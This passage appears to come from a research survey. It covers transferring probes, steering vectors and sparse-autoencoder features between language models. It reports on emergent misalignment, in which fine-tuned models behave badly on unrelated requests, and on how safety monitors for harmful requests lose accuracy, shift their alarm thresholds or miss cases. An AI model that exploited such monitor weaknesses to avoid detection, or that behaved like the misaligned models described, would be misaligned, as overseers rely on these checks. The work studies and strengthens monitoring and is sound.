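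The choice of rule made a large difference in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, especially for Gemma. Probes transferred into Gemma with the probe rule achieved 86% to 91% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probe, compared with −10% to 17% with the steering rule. Steering vectors transferred out of Gemma had 62% to 81% of the native effect with the steering rule, compared with −13% to 7% with the probe rule. A researcher who used the wrong rule in either case could mistakenly conclude that Gemma represents these concepts differently from other models.

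Sending a probe forward can still work if it is a difference in means. Armstrong and colleagues sent forward a sentiment probe of this kind, and it performed well. Sadeghi and Becker found that a difference in means sent forward detects a concept about as well as the target's own difference in means. The target's own was a good sentiment classifier in most of Armstrong and colleagues' target models, but it was barely better than guessing in the Gemma model that Sadeghi and Becker used.

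### Truthfulness and sentiment in three models

Sadeghi and Becker compared detection and steering in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using a layer a little before the middle of each network. They used true and false answers from TruthfulQA for truthfulness, and positive and negative Yelp reviews for sentiment. They scored probes by AUROC, and steering by how much it raised the model's preference for a true answer over the best false one, or for positive words over negative ones at the end of a review.

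A vector can look effective simply because it disturbs the model more. To control for this, the researchers measured how much each intervention changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences, then compared vectors at strengths that produced the same change.

Within each model, the best probe was a different direction from the best steering vector. Probing worked best with a substantial covariance adjustment, which gave an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference in means. The best steering directions were closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, a direction at or near the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and an intermediate direction had 27% to 56% more effect. That extra effect disappeared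 in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering. The best steering direction therefore depends on the set-up, but it differed from the best probe in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

The maps used for transfer were fitted on 12,800 neutral texts, without examples of either concept. The table shows how far above chance the transferred probe performed, as a share of the target model's own above-chance probing performance. It also shows the recovery when the transferred difference in means was used for steering.

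| Source and target | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

The probe did better in 11 of the 12 cases. However, the researchers had decided in advance to count recovery of 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak, and nine cases were inconclusive, mostly because steering recovery fell between 50% and 80%. Only one case, truthfulness from Llama to Gemma, showed strong sharing for the probe and weak sharing for steering. The 12 cases involve only three models, so a peculiarity of any one model would affect eight cases. Sadeghi and Becker therefore describe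 the result as a tendency.

Part of the gap comes from scoring probes by AUROC, which can't exceed 1 and, near that ceiling, falls only slightly even when the probe loses much of its separation. If the scores follow bell curves, a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 that loses a third of the distance between the two groups still has an AUROC of about 0.90, or 84% of its above-chance performance. The transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of the distance between groups. By that measure, they beat steering in nine cases instead of 11, and the nine included all six truthfulness cases.

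The comparison also uses two different directions, an adjusted probe for reading and the plain difference in means for steering. When the researchers used one moderately adjusted direction for both, steering recovery for truthfulness was close to 100% in three of the six pairs and 40% to 50% in the others. Some of the apparent difference between reading and steering may therefore come from using different vectors.

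The maps are another possible cause. They explained 48% to 70% of the variation in the target's activations on new neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Adding a few relevant prompts to the data used to fit the maps, as Armstrong and colleagues did for refusal, might close much of the gap in steering, but high recovery would then be weaker evidence that the models share a representation.

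The closest behaviour to refusal that Sadeghi and Becker studied was abstention, in which a model says it doesn't know the answer. Transferred probes kept 89% to 96% of their above-chance performance at predicting whether the target could answer a question correctly. Transferred steering vectors were tested on questions that the model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, where they reproduced only 30% to 79% of the increase in abstentions that the target's own vectors produced. These probes were further from the ceiling, and they did better than steering in all six pairs by either measure. But refusing a harmful request may work differently. Sudakov and colleagues transferred steering vectors for refusal but probes for wrong answers, so their results don't show whether it does.

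### A misalignment direction that did no better than random ones

Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated requests, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) produced this effect in small models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families. He found a direction for each model by averaging activations over 115 prompts and subtracting the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. He then steered against this direction and counted answers that contained unrequested code or references to insecure programming, a narrow measure of misalignment.

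Each model's own direction cut the number of such answers by 21 to 51. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, except in Gemma, where the result depended on which random vector Syed used.

Six of the 12 directions transferred between model families also worked, with reductions of 13 to 46 answers. The other six had almost no effect. Syed compared each successful direction with a random vector, a vector orthogonal to it, and a direction from the wrong layer or source. A direction failed a comparison if the control had at least half its effect. All six failed against the random vector, and five also failed against the orthogonal one.

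Syed suggests that the target models may be sensitive to any disturbance at the last layer, which he used. But random vectors had little effect in those models when they were as long as the native direction. The carried vectors were probably much longer, so random vectors of their length disrupted the answers too. Comparing the vectors at strengths that produce equal side effects, as Sadeghi and Becker did, would test this. Random controls had almost no effect in Armstrong and colleagues' refusal experiments, so the failure isn't inherent in linear maps.

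The transferred directions worked better for detection than for steering. In 11 of the 12 pairs, they distinguished the fine-tuned model's activations from the original's with 72% to 93% accuracy. Syed concludes that screening models across families is feasible but correcting them is not. The evidence for screening is uneven, because the results for all three pairs into Gemma were very unstable. The direction from Qwen scored 23% there, with an interval from 4% to 97%. Syed used the forward map for detection as well as steering. Using it for detection ruined Sadeghi and Becker's probes in a different Gemma model, and may have contributed to the poor results here.

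Misalignment may also be harder to transfer than refusal because its direction depends on the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared two fine-tuned versions of the same Olmo model, one trained on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. Ablating the insecure-code direction in the medical model made it more misaligned, while ablating its own direction made it less so. The experiment used no map between different models, so an inaccurate map can't explain this failure.

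### Correctness that a probe can read but a model may not use

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, studied whether models use the information they share. They gave 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to models from eight families. They trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then used the probe to predict another model's success, with an average accuracy of 66%.

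To test whether this information affected the models' answers, Usama and Chang removed the part of the activations most useful for predicting correctness. This changed 1.5% of answers in the first test, which was small because there were only five questions that all 14 models in the main group had solved. In a broader test on 224 questions that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% of answers changed. They conclude that models share information about correctness but make little use of it.

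Both parts of this argument are weaker than they look. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the transferred probe added only about three percentage points. The small effect of ablation is also unsurprising, because a probe can predict success by detecting that a question is easy, and there is no particular reason why removing that information would change the model's answer. The result shows that a property can be detectable without controlling behaviour, but it doesn't show that the models lack a shared mechanism for finding the answer.

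The same study measured how similarly the models arranged the questions at different depths. The similarity score was 0.875 in layers before correctness became readable and 0.274 in later layers. This fits the idea that models agree more about how to represent an input than about how to produce an output. But untrained networks scored 0.864 in another comparison, so a high score doesn't by itself show that training led the models to the same representation.

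### Resetting the alarm in the new model

If a probe for harmful requests still works when a developer carries it to a new model, that model's activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones. This doesn't show that a carried steering vector will make the model refuse the harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues found different directions for harm and refusal even within one model, so a harmfulness probe may detect something that only partly determines whether the model refuses. The steering vector needs its own test in the new model, with the forward rule and random vectors that have the same side effect.

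Even when a monitor's ranking transfers, its alarm threshold still needs to be checked on the new model. Suppose a probe scores harmless prompts between 0 and 1 and harmful ones between 3 and 4 in the old model, and the developer sets the alarm at 2. In the new model, the scores might be 3 to 4 for harmless prompts and 6 to 7 for harmful ones. AUROC would still be 1, but the alarm would go off for every prompt. The constant $w^{\top}c$ in the probe rule can cause this kind of shift.

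The method in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* transfers monitors without a map between models. It describes each example by its angles to a fixed set of reference examples that every model has processed, so all models share the same coordinates. On average, transferred monitors kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC. On BeaverTails, a set of safety prompts, AUROC was 0.949 for a model's own monitor and 0.864 for a transferred one. But even a monitor with a higher AUROC can miss many cases when false alarms have to be rare. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), one monitor that combined activations with other signals had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of cases at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%. A lower threshold would catch more cases but raise more false alarms.

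Most of the direct evidence on thresholds comes from changing the prompts while keeping the model fixed. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) transferred probes between 20 domains. AUROC fell only from 0.952 to 0.943, but thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate gave a median rate of 7% in other domains and more than 26% in the worst cases. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), thresholds set on curated harmless prompts produced more false alarms than intended on real users' prompts in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Changing the model could shift the scores further, since it also changes the activations.

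To reset the threshold, a developer can run the new model on many harmless prompts that resemble real traffic and choose the score that only, say, 5% of them exceed. With 200 prompts, only about ten would score above that threshold, so the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. The developer also needs labelled harmful examples from the new model to estimate how many harmful requests the monitor will miss.

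Choosing a new threshold can't fix a probe that has learned the wrong distinction. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested five probes with AUROCs of at least 0.996 on a broad set of harmful and harmless prompts. On 70 closely matched pairs, their AUROCs fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. Thresholds chosen from labelled pairs still left an error of 0.23 to 0.33, because many harmless prompts scored higher than harmful ones, so no threshold could separate the two groups.

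## Sparse features and circuits across models

To find refusal directions or train probes, researchers choose a contrast in advance, such as harmful versus harmless requests. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of features from ordinary text, which researchers then search for features connected with refusal. In circuit analysis, they look for the components that produce refusal. To compare features or circuits across models, researchers must work out which of the second model's thousands of features or hundreds of attention heads corresponds to the one they found in the first.

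### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature strengths $f$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths to zero. The ReLU version sets negative values to zero, and a training penalty keeps the number of active features low. The TopK version keeps only the $k$ largest strengths. Training adjusts both parts to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. Each feature's column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the model's activation space.

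A dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has entries. Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3 units of the first direction plus 4 of the second, or 5 units of the third alone. Training for sparsity favours the third direction because it uses one feature instead of two. If activations like (3, 4) mostly occur in text about poisons, researchers would label the third feature "poisons".

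Features have no natural order, so feature 12 in one dictionary has no special connection with feature 12 in another. Researchers therefore pair features before comparing them. If both dictionaries describe the same model, their features share the same coordinates, so researchers can pair them by cosine similarity. If the dictionaries describe different models, researchers run the same text through both models and pair features that are active on the same tokens. For example, a feature with strengths 0, 3, 0 and 5 on four tokens correlates perfectly with one in another model with strengths 0, 6, 0 and 10. After pairing the features, researchers can also compare how the two sets are arranged in their respective spaces.

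### Different dictionaries from the same model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired features between autoencoders one to one to maximise average cosine similarity, once using the encoder's vectors and once using the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings chose the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared in dictionaries of about 131,000 features for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, and 42% were shared in dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M, a small research model.

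These percentages depend on the autoencoder. Overlap fell when the dictionary was larger or more features could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. ReLU autoencoders overlapped with each other more than TopK ones did. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement.

Many unshared features were meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a written description predicted its activity well. The feature matched to it in the second dictionary was active on characters inside longer words, and the two had an alignment of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

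Among nine dictionaries trained for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in each of the others, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Features must therefore differ greatly in how often they recur, with some appearing in nearly every run and others depending on the starting weights.

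### Which features recur

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for ways to recognise reproducible features from a single training run. They trained three TopK dictionaries of 8,192 features on Pythia-70M and called a feature stable if it had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both other dictionaries. With 64 features active at a time, 64% were stable, compared with 56% for 128 active features and 3% for 256. The activations have only 512 entries, so 256 active features probably allow so many equally good reconstructions that different runs rarely produce the same one.

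The best single predictor of stability was crowding, a feature's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowding distinguished stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for how often a feature was active. Crowded features were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated features to be. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches showed almost no correlation. This suggests that crowded features were matching their true counterparts rather than neighbours of those counterparts.

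More training data makes features more reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million. The table shows how many features were paired with the same reference feature by both encoder and decoder, and how many of those also met the 0.7 threshold.

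| Training tokens | TopK variant, same partner | TopK variant, shared | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

Even the autoencoders trained on the least data reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction does not guarantee reproducible features. The table may also overstate how well independent runs would agree, because in two of the three examples in the paper, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless both dictionaries started from the same initial weights.

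According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the features that vary with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds. For example, suppose one dictionary contains the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another contains (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine between a feature in one and a feature in the other is 0.67, so none would count as shared. If refusal occupied a space like this, its individual features could change from run to run while the space stayed the same.

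Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about individual features. They propose that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of features, and that larger dictionaries recover more of the set, starting with those most common in the training text. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had matches in every larger dictionary, the largest of which had 131,000. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. The theory is consistent with Paulo and Belrose's results if many of their unshared features were rare, but Lim and colleagues found that frequency only weakly predicts stability.

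### When a feature seems to be missing from the second model

The match rate between two models' features is informative only in comparison with the rate between dictionaries trained on one model with different random seeds. If two dictionaries for Llama share only 30% of their features, a 28% match between Llama and Qwen would suggest almost no difference between the models. Finding a refusal feature in Llama but no counterpart in Qwen would not by itself show that Qwen handles refusal differently, because most features in one Llama dictionary would also have no counterpart in the other.

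Autoencoders may be especially likely to miss refusal features. Researchers often train them on web text, which rarely shows an assistant declining a request. Under Peng and colleagues' theory, a dictionary of limited size would tend to leave out such rare features, even if they strongly affect a chat model's behaviour.

A fairer search would start with a refusal feature that recurs across seeds in the source model and look for it in several dictionaries for the target, trained partly on conversations that contain refusals. As a separate check, researchers can find and test the target's own refusal direction, even if no single feature in its dictionary matches the source's.

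### Similar arrangements of features in different models

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested whether corresponding features are arranged in similar ways in different models. They ran web text through two models and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity was most correlated with its own. They then compared the paired features' decoder directions using two similarity scores that are unaffected by rotation.

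The first score, SVCCA, finds weighted sums of one model's coordinates that correlate with weighted sums of the other's across the feature pairs. The second, RSA, measures the distance between every two features within each model, then compares how those distances rank in the two models. As a baseline, Lan and colleagues recalculated both scores with features paired at random.

| Models | Layers | SVCCA, matched pairs | SVCCA, random pairs | RSA, matched pairs |
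|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 11 and 21 | 0.70 | 0.009 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruct version | 12 and 12 | 0.84 | 0.008 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B | 25 and 25 | 0.30 | – | – |

The random RSA scores for the two Gemma comparisons were below 0.001. Middle layers were generally the most similar. Features from a trained Pythia model had little in common with those from a version with random weights, so the similarity doesn't come only from patterns in the text.

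The high SVCCA and lower RSA scores suggest that one arrangement is a stretched or skewed version of the other. A fitted linear map can correct for that, so the result supports the assumption behind using such maps to transfer directions between models. Bello and colleagues compared dictionaries for the same two Gemma 2 models without this pairing step.

However, the scores usually cover only a minority of features. Lan and colleagues removed features that were most active on punctuation or spaces, pairs whose most activating tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs, but half for Gemma-1-2B and its instruct version and only 7% for the two Llama models. Removing the punctuation and spacing features raised the scores significantly. The random baseline shows that the pairing matters, but not whether the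 discarded features have counterparts in the other model.

A low score between two models could also come from poor autoencoders. Two autoencoders for Pythia-70M with different seeds had an average similarity of 0.38 at the same layer, which is lower than the score between the two Gemma 2 models. Lan and colleagues trained both on 100 million tokens, about 1% of the data used for the published Pythia autoencoders that they used elsewhere.

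Groups of features with related meanings were often similar across models too. For 24 features about emotions, SVCCA between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M was 0.83, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairs. But features for countries in the two small Gemma models weren't clearly more similar than the shuffled pairs. None of the six categories in the main results concerns harm or refusal.

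Pairing features by their activity on the same tokens only works if both models split text the same way. All the model pairs therefore came from a single developer's line, so the results don't show whether Llama's features correspond to Qwen's.

### One dictionary for two models

Researchers can avoid pairing altogether by training one dictionary on several models at once. Lan and colleagues name two methods that do this, universal sparse autoencoders and crosscoders. In a crosscoder for models A and B, each feature has a single strength $f_i$ but a separate direction in each model:

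$$x^A \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad x^B \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B .$$

A feature counts as shared if its vectors $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ have similar lengths, and as specific to one model if the other model's vector is close to zero.

Crosscoder training favours shared features, because one active feature can reduce the error in both models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports 18,940 features shared between a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model, and 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model. Some of the shared features had almost exactly opposite directions in the two models. The paper suggests that the standard method overestimates shared structure when the models' activations differ substantially. The opposite directions are hard to interpret, though, because the cosine between vectors from two models means little unless the models share coordinates.

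*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reduces the pressure to learn shared features by reserving some features for each model. Features reserved for model A can't help reconstruct model B's activations, so training doesn't push them to be shared. However, the crosscoder could learn the same concept separately in each model's reserved set, which would make a shared concept look specific to one model. Researchers therefore still have to look for the concept in the other model before treating a reserved feature as a real difference.

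### Refusal features in a base model's dictionary

Evidence about refusal features in separately trained models is scarce. The more direct tests apply a base model's autoencoder to the chat version of the same model. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) did this for Gemma and reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the original. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations raised the similarity to 0.98.

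The paper describes the second figure as slightly better, but the difference matters more for ablation, where the effect depends on the square of the cosine. Ablating the base autoencoder's version of the refusal direction would remove 74% of an activation along the true direction, compared with 96% for the chat autoencoder's version. Still, the base model's features can express most of the chat model's refusal direction, which fits the evidence that the two models share coordinates. This doesn't show that the base model has a refusal feature, because the autoencoder can rebuild the direction from many features that individually have little to do with refusal.

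*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) broke down the refusal direction of the Qwen3-1.7B Instruct model into individual features, using a 32,768-feature autoencoder trained on the base model. Most of the features reflected the style of refusals, and only one produced the causal effect, by promoting the token that opens a refusal. An autoencoder trained on a base model can therefore contain a feature that drives refusals in the Instruct model. But model families open their refusals with different words, so a feature with the same role in another family might have to promote a different token.

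The study found no similar feature for wrong answers. The strongest features for wrong answers tracked topic, phrasing and formatting. This may be a real difference between refusing and giving a wrong answer. But the search used one dictionary, trained on the base model. A dictionary trained with a different seed, or on the Instruct model's own activations, might have contained such a feature.

### When two circuits count as the same

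Comparing circuits raises a similar problem, because the numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five axes on which mechanisms in two models can correspond. Several examples below involve induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next.

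| Axis | What the mechanisms have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same job | Models of various sizes have induction heads |
| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training | Several specialised circuits begin to form after about 2 to 10 billion tokens |
| Positional | They sit at a similar depth | Induction heads tend to occupy similar relative depths |
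| Relational | They interact with other components in the same way | An induction head works together with a head that attends to the previous token |
| Configurational | They have the same geometric form | Features for the months form a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3 8B |

Trott describes the configurational axis only in general terms, so the example of the months comes from research that Lan and colleagues cite. Trott treats functional correspondence as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the other axes as further ways to compare them. By this standard, the refusal directions that Arditi and colleagues found in thirteen models correspond in function but only loosely in position, because the best layer varied widely between models.

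### The same behaviour from different layers

Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds each. In all four sizes, these heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Their growth curves correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. These correlations add little to the finding about timing, because any curves that rise at about the same time and then level off will correlate strongly.

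The heads' positions were much less consistent. In Pythia-14M, the heads tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. Trott measured only the heads' attention patterns and did not test whether the heads affected the model's predictions.

Rivière and Trott found the same pattern with ambiguous words in *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025). "Lamb" is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb", and some heads attend from the noun to the adjective that shows which meaning is intended. In all nine seeds of Pythia-14M, this attention rose most sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the model's ability to distinguish the meanings improved at similar times. But the head that attended most strongly to the adjective was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others.

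In the standard release of Pythia-14M, Rivière and Trott also disabled the attention patterns of two such heads in layer 3, which harmed the model's performance more than disabling two other heads in the same layer. They didn't repeat this test in the other seeds, so the evidence that the layer varies between seeds comes from attention patterns. Still, a claim that the key head is in layer 3 would be wrong for about half of the models, even though the models differ only in their random seed.

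This variation should matter less for directions than for circuits, because researchers who measure the residual stream after layer 4 can detect the head's contribution whichever layer the head is in. Transferring a direction from one seed to another would still require a map between the two models' activation spaces.

### Circuits in larger models

Larger models can spread the same function across more components. Pythia-410M has 16 times as many attention heads as Pythia-14M. When Rivière and Trott disabled six of the larger model's most promising heads for resolving ambiguous nouns, the effect was about a thirtieth as large as in the smaller model and disappeared at the layer that performed best. They suggest that other heads have overlapping functions.

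The larger model's heads also worked in a wider range of sentences. Several still attended to the adjective in phrases such as "friendly sort of lamb", while only one head in the smaller model did. Some of the larger model's heads also responded to both nouns and verbs that settled a word's meaning. Heads that perform the same function in two models on one kind of sentence can therefore behave differently on another.

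Trott reports that Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed several circuits, including one for making verbs agree with their subjects, through the training of Pythia models of different sizes. The circuits developed on fairly similar schedules. These studies suggest that a circuit's function and the timing of its development are more consistent across model sizes than the importance of any one attention head. But all the Pythia models have the same developer and training data, and none has had safety tuning, so the results can't show how circuits vary between chat models from different families.

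### Comparisons of refusal circuits

There is little direct evidence on whether refusal circuits correspond between models. The closest comparison is Nguyen and colleagues' study of training recipes. The most influential components in their models were often similar in position but different in function, to use Trott's terms, because some promoted refusal and others opposed it. The attention heads behind knowledge-based and safety-based refusals were also at different depths in different models. Cristofano claims that refusal circuits are universal, but this claim concerns mixtures of concept directions, so it doesn't show that models share the components that produce refusals.

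The Pythia results make it more important to know how much refusal circuits vary by chance, which Nguyen and colleagues couldn't measure because they ran each recipe only once. The variation may be smaller than in Pythia, because safety tuning starts with heads and MLPs already formed in pretraining, whereas each Pythia run started from scratch. Tuning one base model with several seeds would measure this variation, and saving checkpoints during tuning would show whether the refusal circuits also develop at the same time across seeds.
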